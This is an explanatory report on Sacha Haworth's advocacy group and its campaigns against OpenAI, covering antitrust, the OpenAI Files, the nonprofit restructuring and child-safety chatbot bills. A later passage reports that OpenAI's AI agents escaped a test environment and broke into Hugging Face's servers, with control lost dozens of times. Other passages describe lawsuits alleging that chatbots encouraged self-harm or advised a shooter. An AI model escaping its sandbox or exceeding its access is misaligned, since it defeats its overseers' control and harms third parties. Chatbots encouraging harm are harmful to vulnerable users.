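# Sacha Haworth and the Tech Oversight Project's campaigns on OpenAI accountability

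## Who Sacha Haworth is and why she treats AI as a problem of corporate power

Sacha Haworth is the executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that presses Congress, state legislatures and regulators to restrain large technology companies. She previously worked on Democratic election campaigns. Her group began work in January 2022, mainly to pass a competition bill, and she has since extended its case against large technology companies to artificial intelligence, particularly OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In June 2025, her group and the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, published The OpenAI Files, a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI. Haworth argues that a handful of companies gained too much power over the internet, used it badly, and may now gain similar power over AI.

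### From election campaigns to the Tech Oversight Project

Haworth's official Tech Oversight Project biography lists jobs on Capitol Hill and at the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee and House Majority PAC, which both work to elect Democrats to the House of Representatives. During the 2020 presidential election, she ran the paid media program of American Bridge 21st Century, a Democratic group. The program aimed to win over former Trump voters in rural areas through television, radio, digital ads and mail. She holds a master's degree in public policy from Georgetown University. InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, says she also worked for several candidates, including Kyrsten Sinema, Jon Ossoff and Abdul El-Sayed, whom she advised in his unsuccessful run for governor of Michigan. El-Sayed won a US Senate seat in November 2026. *A New Agenda for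 Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) reports that his platform included a federal agency to regulate the most advanced AI models.

The new group took its methods from that world. Competition Policy International's *Tech Oversight Project Pushes For New Antitrust Legislation* (2022) described plans for "campaign-style" tactics against NetChoice and the Connected Commerce Council, two industry-funded groups running ads against regulation. Haworth wanted to be "a direct counterweight" to them. The Tech Oversight Project's *About Us* page now lists research, rapid response and "aggressive media tactics". Rapid response means issuing a statement on the day of a ruling or hearing, while reporters are still writing. The group also buys television ads, signs coalition letters and commissions polls.

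In one of those polls, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) and the firm Public Policy Polling surveyed 708 registered voters in January 2025, when the Biden administration was preparing an order to speed up the construction of AI data centers. Fifty-eight percent opposed clearing the way for the centers, and 75 percent wanted Congress to make the companies pay for their extra demand for energy. The wording probably raised the first figure, since the group's summary of the question describes "massive data centers" that consume water and land and cause pollution. Seventy-two percent became less likely to support the order when they learned that it would allow building in national parks without environmental review. Polls of this kind measure how voters react to a campaign's message more than what they thought beforehand.

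Technical AI safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities or look for ways to train them to behave reliably, but Haworth's group does not run such experiments. Nor is litigation its main tool, as it is for NetChoice, which sued in February 2025 to stop a Maryland law on children's online safety. Haworth responded to that suit with a press statement. Her evidence therefore comes largely from other people's work, such as court records, leaked documents and journalism, and readers must go to those sources to check her claims.

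### Funders, allies and the charge of partisanship

At launch, most of the group's money came from Omidyar Network and the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project. Omidyar Network is the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Economic Security Project is a nonprofit led by Chris Hughes, a Facebook co-founder who had called for that company's breakup. In one version of its website, the Tech Oversight Project attributes "100% of its funding" to philanthropies and names these two, but omits the donations it takes through ActBlue, a fundraising platform for Democratic and progressive causes. On its current *About Us* page, the group credits "everyday people" and names no funders.

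The group has also worked with companies that stand to gain from its success. In November 2022 the Tech Oversight Project (2022) launched a six-figure television campaign with DuckDuckGo, Yelp, Roku, Neeva, Proton, Andi and Kelkoo, which pooled their resources. The ad supported the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill against self-preferencing, in which a platform favors its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. DuckDuckGo had a direct interest in the bill because its search engine competes with Google's.

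Carl Szabo of NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, has accused tech critics in general of conflicts of interest. In NetChoice's *Big Tech's Professional Opponents Strike at Google*, he calls them "an industry for activists" and says rivals use the cause to "put on the moniker of consumer protection." InfluenceWatch, which writes from the political right, labels Haworth's group "left-of-center" and describes its child-safety aims as censorship.

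Haworth defends her side as smaller and more open. In 2022 she said she was "proud to stand shoulder to shoulder" with the smaller companies, and the group describes its joint projects as public. In July 2025, after Bloomberg reported that Meta was helping to fund a child-safety coalition, she objected that companies "secretly fund groups and refuse to answer questions about it". Her contrast is partly fair, because the 2022 announcement named the partners and anyone could discount the message accordingly. But disclosure does not remove the shared interest, and a group that attacks hidden funding weakens its position when it stops naming its own main funders.

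The Tech Oversight Project's staff and much of its tone are Democratic, but its proposals have drawn support from both parties. Haworth and her deputy, Kyle Morse, both come from Democratic politics. The competition bill had a Republican co-sponsor, Chuck Grassley, and cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee by 16 votes to 6, according to the Office of Senator Klobuchar's *ICYMI*. Haworth also warned the Biden administration against giving "a handout to Big Tech" on data centers, and in February 2025 the Tech Oversight Project joined a bipartisan letter supporting Gail Slater, President Trump's nominee to run antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department.

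### The antitrust argument

By Big Tech, Haworth usually means Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon. She called all four monopolies in a C-SPAN debate with Szabo, from which the Tech Oversight Project (2023) published excerpts. Her case for applying antitrust law, the law against monopolies and the suppression of competition, to AI rests on three premises:

- Dominant firms control inputs that AI developers need, such as computing power and data, and the channels through which AI products reach users.
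- In earlier markets these firms used that kind of control against competitors and consumers.
- Governments should therefore act before the AI market closes, because reopening it later would be much harder.

Her clearest statement on distribution concerns Google. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. The company had been paying Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers. On 2 September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data with competitors, but he let the payments continue and did not make Google sell its Chrome browser. Haworth said in a statement that day (Tech Oversight Project, 2025) that Google was already a dominant player in generative AI because of its "interlocking monopolies and distribution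 advantage". She added that search is "one of the largest avenues for future AI queries". When someone types a question into the default search box, Google's own AI answers it, and a rival company has to persuade that person to use its chatbot instead.

The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* similarly argues that the large firms have rigged the market by locking in business customers.

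As examples of past harm, Haworth cites self-preferencing, Facebook's purchase of Instagram and what she calls collusion among the giants to protect one another's core businesses. Mehta's ruling strongly supports her case against Google. Her charge against all four companies is harder to sustain. She told C-SPAN that Amazon has "nearly 100% of the online marketplace", which cannot be right because Walmart, eBay and Target also sell online. In November 2025 another federal judge found that the government had not proved that Meta holds a monopoly in social networking. Haworth has nevertheless extended her worry about spreading power to other industries. In a May 2025 opinion piece for MSNBC, which appears in the Tech Oversight Project's *News & Updates*, she opposed a cryptocurrency bill, arguing that it would let the largest companies run their own financial systems.

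Haworth argued for early action in her first remarks on ChatGPT in 2023, saying that tech giants "gobble up competitors" and that the pattern must not repeat itself in AI. According to Mozilla's *Tech Oversight Project* profile, she took this concern to members of the National Economic Council, the White House office for economic policy. Some competition scholars share it. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* reports that many officials admitted having missed the dynamics that produced today's giants, and warns that AI markets could "tip", meaning that most customers end up with one or a few firms. It also acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to prevent this.

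### The case that AI markets are competitive

Mehta gave the most consequential reply, writing that the "emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. He thought products such as ChatGPT had begun to put pressure on Google that was missing when the case started. Google made the same argument, saying "competition is intense" in a statement quoted in AdExchanger's *Judge Mehta's Remedies for Google's Search Monopoly Won't Cure What Ails Publishers*. In *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, the antitrust scholar Melamed (2025) concluded that the judge had mostly matched the remedy to the wrong and was right not to order a breakup.

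There is also an economic argument. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes a possible market in which computing power keeps getting cheaper and extra scale brings diminishing gains, so more firms could afford a "good enough" model and compete with the leaders. The article still recommends that enforcers watch for exclusionary conduct, and its reasoning applies less well to the most capable models, whose developers keep building larger data centers. But wealth has not guaranteed the lead. In April 2026, Haworth's own group linked to a news report that Meta was trying to catch up with Google and OpenAI after spending billions.

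Haworth dismissed the judge's reasoning about generative AI as "speculative". This understates the evidence, since several companies do compete to build the best model. Her point about distribution holds up better against that evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that Mehta's order leaves the main offense largely untouched, because Google may keep paying for default placement. The two sides disagree about whether a better chatbot can win users away from a rival that owns the place where they start. ChatGPT's growth suggests that it can, but doesn't show that a smaller newcomer could do the same.

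Haworth's campaign on data centers does not depend on her antitrust argument. The complaint is that companies pass their costs on to households, which a competitive AI industry could do just as easily as a monopoly, and it might build even more data centers. The Tech Oversight Project's *Make Big Tech Pay* page calls for an end to state and local tax breaks and for the SHIELD Act, a bill that would make very large energy users pay for their own grid infrastructure. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a pledge at the White House to offset such costs. Ruddock (2026) criticized the pledge as nonbinding and unenforceable in *Trump and Big Tech's PR Campaign for Data Centers is Too Little*.

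### Whether OpenAI is Big Tech

OpenAI was not among Haworth's original four companies, and it is an odd addition if the test is market dominance. In the Google case, OpenAI's success as a challenger persuaded the judge to treat Google more leniently. If Haworth is right about Google's hold on distribution, OpenAI is one of the companies it harms. OpenAI has also depended on larger firms, including Microsoft, which invested billions of dollars in it and for years supplied its computing power. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, treats Microsoft as a competitor too.

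The answer is different if the test is size rather than dominance. The same interview discusses OpenAI's billion users, a reach that few companies have ever had. Haworth has sometimes conflated size and dominance, as when she told C-SPAN that a company of "a certain size as a monopoly" becomes a risk to democracy and national security. Opponents of the competition bill object to treating the two as the same. ITIF's *Coalition Urges Congress to Reject AICOA* (2026) criticizes the bill for selecting companies by revenue and number of users "without any demonstration of actual market dominance." But applying size thresholds is faster than proving dominance in court. The government sued Google over search in October 2020 and got its remedies almost five years later. Thresholds also cover companies that are large but not dominant, and OpenAI may be one of them.

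In practice the group calls OpenAI "Big Tech" mainly because of how the company behaves. In September 2025 it referred to Google, OpenAI and Meta as "Big Tech AI companies" over the danger their chatbots posed to children. By May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026) was using "Big Tech" for the backers of a political network that it described as funded by OpenAI, the data-analysis company Palantir and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In its April 2026 newsletter *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem*, the group wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "just like every other Big Tech CEO" and that such men "will never put safety before growth."

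This makes sense as political language, but it no longer uses "monopoly" in its legal sense. A court asked to break up a company for monopolization would require proof of market power, which Haworth has not offered for OpenAI. Most of her demands on OpenAI concern child safety, disclosure or legal liability, and rules on these don't depend on such proof.

### Loss of control and extinction

Haworth's statements on AI deal with competition, children, household bills and political influence. Some organizations that campaign on AI have much larger fears. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, for instance, lists loss of human control and possible human extinction among the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Haworth does not appear to have publicly made or rejected that argument.

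Her group has come closest to the subject in its April 2026 newsletter, which drew on a profile of Altman in *The New Yorker*. Altman had promised 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources to its "superalignment" team, which was set up to address the risk that smarter AI might work against humanity. Researchers told the magazine that the team got less than 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. The group presented the episode as evidence that Altman breaks his word, and did not estimate how likely the danger is. The newsletter text does not carry Haworth's name.

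She does work with people who hold the stronger view. The same newsletter announced a letter, with 13 other organizations including AI safety groups, that asked Democratic members of Congress to disavow the endorsement of an AI industry super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Tech Oversight quoted a passage from the letter about AI's risks to "children, workers, and communities". People could agree with that passage whether they fear extinction or find the idea far-fetched, so Haworth's signature doesn't show which view she holds.

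## The OpenAI Files and the dispute over nonprofit control

Haworth's most detailed case against OpenAI relies on research that the Midas Project began. Field reports in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, an article in The Verge, that Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, collected public information about the company for about a year and spent a month turning it into a report. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published the report at openaifiles.org on 18 June 2025. It is more than 50 pages long and, by the publishers' count, uses over 200 sources, including corporate disclosures, legal complaints, press reports and testimony from former employees.

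The Tech Oversight Project's contribution to the OpenAI Files is unclear. The website credits the Midas Project with collecting the documents and names both groups as copyright holders. The Tech Oversight Project issued a press release with a statement from Haworth, but there appears to be no public account of any research, writing or money it supplied.

Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material had already appeared in the press. The publishers say they took no funding or help from Elon Musk, Anthropic, Google or any other competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune.

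### The four areas of concern

*The OpenAI Files* (2025), by the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, covers OpenAI's restructuring, its chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

The strongest evidence on restructuring comes from OpenAI's own statements. In 2019 the company wrote that its structure put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it proposed a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The site presents the 2024 statement as OpenAI's position "now", although the company had revised that plan by the time the Files appeared. The revised plan still included a public benefit corporation and removed the limit on investors' profits, so the contrast holds on those points.

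The section of The OpenAI Files on Altman's integrity draws on people who worked closely with him. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said, "I don't feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do). Co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that Altman should not have his "finger on the button". The journalist Karen Hao made both remarks public. They show that two senior colleagues distrusted Altman, but not what he had done to cause it.

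The best-documented example in the collection concerns transparency. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement, which its reporter had seen, never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned that were probably worth millions of dollars. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released former employees from the terms.

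To examine conflicts of interest, the two groups estimated Altman's personal investments and listed companies he had invested in that also had dealings with OpenAI, including Helion Energy, Reddit, Stripe and the chip company Rain AI. Some were partners or suppliers, and others were in talks about being bought.

The recommendations fall under three headings: responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. The publishers wanted OpenAI to keep the profit cap, put its mission first, vet its leaders for conflicts of interest and accept outside checks on whether it kept its promises.

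### Nonprofit control and the profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, governed by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. Nonprofit control meant that the directors owed their duty to the mission and could put it ahead of profit, for example by holding back a lucrative product or dismissing the chief executive, whatever investors wanted. They dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave, showing that even under the old structure the board's legal power had little effect without the staff's support.

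OpenAI's profit cap limited investors' returns to 100 times the sum they invested, so the nonprofit would receive the excess if the company became extraordinarily successful. If a $1 million investment earned $150 million, the investor would keep $100 million and the nonprofit would receive the remaining $50 million. Without a cap, the investor would keep the full $150 million.

Such a high cap would matter only if returns were enormous. The Files put OpenAI's venture funding at $60 billion. If all of that money had carried the maximum cap, investors could have collected up to $6 trillion, or 20 times the company's value at the time. The Files defend the cap as a safeguard for that case, in which AI does all human work and a few shareholders would otherwise own the proceeds.

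The restructuring went through two main versions. The table compares them with the arrangement they replaced.

| | Old structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board, with the nonprofit as a shareholder | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| When the mission overrides profit | Always, at least on paper | Never automatically, because directors balance the two | In safety and security decisions; elsewhere directors balance the two |
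| What state attorneys general can do | Supervise the charity and, through it, the business | Supervise a charity that no longer runs the business | Supervise the charity and hold OpenAI to written commitments |
| What the nonprofit gets | Profits above the investors' caps | Shares, with no caps on other investors | About 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, with no caps on other investors |

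The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had power over the restructuring because they supervise charities. Fortune reported that critics of the first proposal warned it would strip both offices of their oversight. Under the final agreements, OpenAI must meet with them regularly and give them 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

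The nonprofit exchanged a claim on extreme profits for a large stake that gains value with any success. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft got a slightly larger stake of 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The nonprofit can spend money much sooner under this arrangement, but it will get a smaller share if OpenAI ever makes the extreme profits that the cap was meant for.

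### Whether the Files changed the outcome

The Files cannot have caused OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control, because the company announced that reversal on 5 May 2025, six weeks before the report came out. In April, Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, had asked the two attorneys general to oppose the first plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the attorneys general with prompting the change. EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026) claims part of the credit on behalf of a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups that had pushed the state to investigate.

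The Files may have influenced the final terms, since they came out four months before the October agreements. They warned that the revised plan might leave the nonprofit without enough authority to enforce the mission, and the attorneys general secured more authority for it. But other critics asked for similar protections, and no public evidence appears to connect any of the terms to the Files. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta attributed the concessions to his office's investigation and "extensive negotiations".

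The report's recommendations had mixed results. OpenAI abolished the cap, and the mission now takes priority only in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal but still contrary to the charity's mission. Haworth does not appear to have commented publicly on the October deal.

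### Haworth's three charges against Altman

Johnston described his work to The Verge as an "archival project" and said that readers should draw their own conclusions. The same day, Haworth said in the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that Altman had lied to the board repeatedly, was guilty of self-dealing and had "refused to invest in product safety".

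The charge of lying has the most support. When the board fired Altman, it said that he had not been "consistently candid". Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later said that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies (Fortune, 2024). Those are accusations of withholding information, which is not always lying. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts a more direct example, in which Altman told directors that a safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one.

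Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing, found a "loss of trust" but concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Fortune (2024). Critics question how much that review proves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a 2026 investigation in which current and former employees said they were shocked by how little of the review OpenAI had disclosed. Former colleagues have accused Altman of misleading the board several times, and at least one of their examples involves a false statement. Haworth presented their accusation as an established fact, which it was not.

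Her second charge, self-dealing, went further than the evidence available in June 2025. Self-dealing means using a position of trust to arrange transactions that benefit oneself. The report showed that Altman owned stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. This is a conflict of interest, but proving self-dealing would also require evidence that he influenced the deals or that their terms favored him.

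More evidence came out in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, accused it of betraying its charitable purpose. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned assessment from autumn 2026, court documents showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that had dealings with OpenAI. One was the chipmaker Cerebras, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a director, Adam D'Angelo, also had shares. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the October 2025 agreements. On 8 May 2026, Comer (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Altman in a letter for information about conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers. These facts make Haworth's suspicion more reasonable than when she voiced it, but they do not show what part Altman played in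 the contracts.

The third charge, that OpenAI "refused to invest" in safety, is wrong as worded. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, said in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was complaining about the priorities of a company that had funded a safety team. Testimony at the trial also counted against Haworth's charge. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, said the committee had formally requested delays to two model releases and nobody at the company had resisted. Haworth could fairly have said, based on the evidence in the Files, that OpenAI invested too little in safety.

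The trial settled none of these charges. Arab News' *Elon Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late* reported that testimony dealt at length with Altman's integrity. OpenAI's lawyers responded by attacking Musk. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims.

The date of the alleged breach was crucial. Musk argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, when, by his account, a $10 billion investment by Microsoft removed the profit caps. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI replied that his donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had violated its charitable duties. Musk said he would appeal.

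### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI also used the Musk case to demand information from organizations that had criticized it. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including the Midas Project. Johnston said that OpenAI wanted to know who funded his group and whom it had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees. Another recipient was Encode, an AI policy group that had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring.

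Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company was defending itself against Musk and had reason to ask who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with him. That explanation is plausible for Encode, which had taken Musk's side in court. It is less convincing as a reason to seek the Midas Project's contacts with reporters and lawmakers, since OpenAI could ask about Musk's money without requesting a list of everyone the group had talked to. The Files had already denied any support from Musk, although OpenAI did not have to accept that denial.

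### The first year under the agreements

By autumn 2026, outside groups could check whether the nonprofit was using the powers it had kept. Not For Private Gain (2026) examined 20 commitments in September. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, often because nothing public suggested otherwise. One was partly met, and three were too early or too uncertain to judge. It found OpenAI potentially in breach of the other three, which concerned putting the mission first in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. Two of its five authors work for Encode, so the assessment comes from committed critics, but they credited OpenAI where they found progress and welcomed Kolter's testimony about the delayed releases.

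Their main worry followed a serious failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. They resumed the tests on 7 July, three days after the agents had crashed an internal server. The nonprofit had kept full authority over this kind of decision. It is not public whether its safety committee knew of the earlier warnings. The committee was made up of part-time directors and appeared to have no dedicated staff.

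The nonprofit's independence also depends on who sits on its board. The agreements required a second director, besides Kolter, who was not also on the company's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the safety committee and may attend the company's board meetings without a vote. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

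His appointment met the requirement about six weeks early, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still govern the company as well. The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That is fair, because most of the directors who must check the company are also responsible for its commercial success.

The report card probably comes from EyesOnOpenAI, because it refers to a letter that "we" sent to Bonta in May 2026, and the coalition wrote to him that month. The letter asked him to revisit the agreement and order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. Neither document should count as Haworth's position. The Economic Security Project, one of her group's original funders, hosts the coalition's announcement, but that does not make the Tech Oversight Project a member of the coalition.

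OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, and the first had apparently not come out by early December 2026. In June, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A special class of shares gives the Foundation the power to choose the company's directors, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep this power after the sale. The Foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion by September.

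On 16 November, Bonta sued both the OpenAI nonprofit and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, so a ruling may not settle whether OpenAI has kept its 2025 commitments.

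## Chatbots, children and the right of states to regulate AI

California could sue over the Hugging Face attack because Congress has left states free to apply their own laws to AI companies. Haworth wants to preserve that freedom, mainly to protect children. She argues that chatbots are already harming young people, that states have begun to respond, and that a federal law canceling the states' rules would not replace them.

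### The harms Haworth cites

On 16 September 2025, three parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee what had happened after their children began confiding in AI chatbots. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine had each lost a teenage son to suicide. A mother testifying as "Jane Doe" described her son's decline after he downloaded Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. She said it had been marketed as "fun and safe" with an age rating of 12 plus (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children*, 2025). Haworth's group responded that day by accusing Google, OpenAI and Meta of recklessly endangering children. Its statement, excerpted on the Tech Oversight Project's *Youth Online Safety* page, cited "lawsuit after lawsuit after lawsuit". Most of the detailed evidence comes from lawsuits, and a complaint gives only one side's account.

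Adam Raine, Matthew's son, was 16 when he died in April 2025. Nobody disputes that he had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. According to the Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Encouraged School Shooter to Target Children* (2026), his parents' suit also alleges that ChatGPT advised him on methods, offered to draft his suicide note and "positioned itself" as his only confidant. The group says that OpenAI responded by blaming the victim. In a November 2025 court filing, the company denied causing his death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and evaded its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then continue a dangerous conversation.

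By April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026) was stating as fact that Adam and Sewell Setzer III, Garcia's 14-year-old son, had each died "after being encouraged to self-harm by Big Tech AI chatbots", although whether chatbots had encouraged them was disputed. Sewell had used Character.AI, a start-up with ties to Google. The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle his mother's lawsuit, so no jury decided her claims.

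OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped.

Haworth went further beyond the evidence on 11 May 2026, when she said that ChatGPT "advised a mass shooter to target children". She was referring to the April 2025 attack at Florida State University. Her statement appears to draw on a lawsuit by Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed. According to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*, the complaint alleges that the accused gunman asked how many victims a school shooting needed to get national attention, and that ChatGPT answered "usually 3 or more dead". Haworth's group says the chatbot added that a shooting would attract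 more coverage if it involved several children. Such an answer is disturbing, but it is not advice to attack children, and both of the people killed were adults.

OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT only provided publicly available information. But Florida's attorney general alleged, when he announced a criminal investigation of the company, that the chatbot had told the man what ammunition to use and when to strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter* (2026).

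In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harms to children (Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*), but that case concerned social media. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October may test the claims against ChatGPT more broadly. They say the company broke their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

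### The GUARD Act and New York's chatbot law

Haworth has backed two main bills on chatbots and children. Her group endorsed the federal GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, the day the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously. In June, she urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign New York's bill.

| | GUARD Act (S.3062) | New York law (S.9051/A.10379) |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots for under-18s | Banned | Allowed, but without 12 categories of "unsafe" features |
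| Age checks | Required for users of all chatbots | Several methods, at least one without government ID; companies must delete the age data afterwards |
| Penalties | Criminal penalties for companies | Up to $25,000 per violation; the state can also seek to shut a chatbot down |
| Position in early December 2026 | Awaiting a vote of the full Senate | Signed on 28 October; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

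The GUARD Act's criminal penalties cover chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Every chatbot would also have to disclose that it is not human and has no professional credentials. Haworth's group describes the companion ban more mildly than Hawley does, as a limit on companies' "ability to provide companion chatbots to minors". It also notes that states could add their own protections.

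The bill's prospects depend partly on the House. In August, another Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with a package the House had passed, which several senators had called "toothless".

New York's law bars companion chatbots from pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm or holding lewd conversations when they talk to children, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. It also bars them from encouraging children to keep conversations secret or avoid trusted adults (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). In June, Haworth called the bill "the strongest youth AI protections in the country". California has since passed a law that could also be called the strongest. It requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove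 those risks and submit to an independent audit.

OpenAI has also made child-safety proposals, which complicates Haworth's advice in May that Congress treat it "as a foe, not a partner" for as long as it opposes regulation. In January 2026 the company joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in proposing a California ballot measure on chatbots and children. The proposal does not prove Haworth wrong, because a company can support one rule to prevent a stricter one. It is unclear whether she or Tech Oversight California, her group's state arm, took a public position on the measure.

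### Age checks, privacy and free speech

A company cannot treat children differently without knowing which users they are, so a rule meant for minors means checking adults as well. Users may have to hand over an identity document or a face scan, which someone could steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos from a contractor. Many had sent in the photos to prove their age. Age checks also make it harder to ask a chatbot anonymously about an illness, an abusive partner or one's sexuality.

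Critics say the bills would also cut young people off from useful tools. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that New York's definitions would cover educational and research tools as well as companions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, asked Hochul to veto the bill. CCIA (2026) called it an "unworkable ban" and objected that New York already had a law on AI companions, which had taken effect only in November 2025 and whose effects nobody had yet measured. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. She writes for ITIF, a think tank that receives money from technology companies.

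Supporters reply that a child can lie to get past a box asking for a birth date. New York's rules on deleting data and offering an alternative to government ID reduce the privacy risk, though users must still trust companies to follow them.

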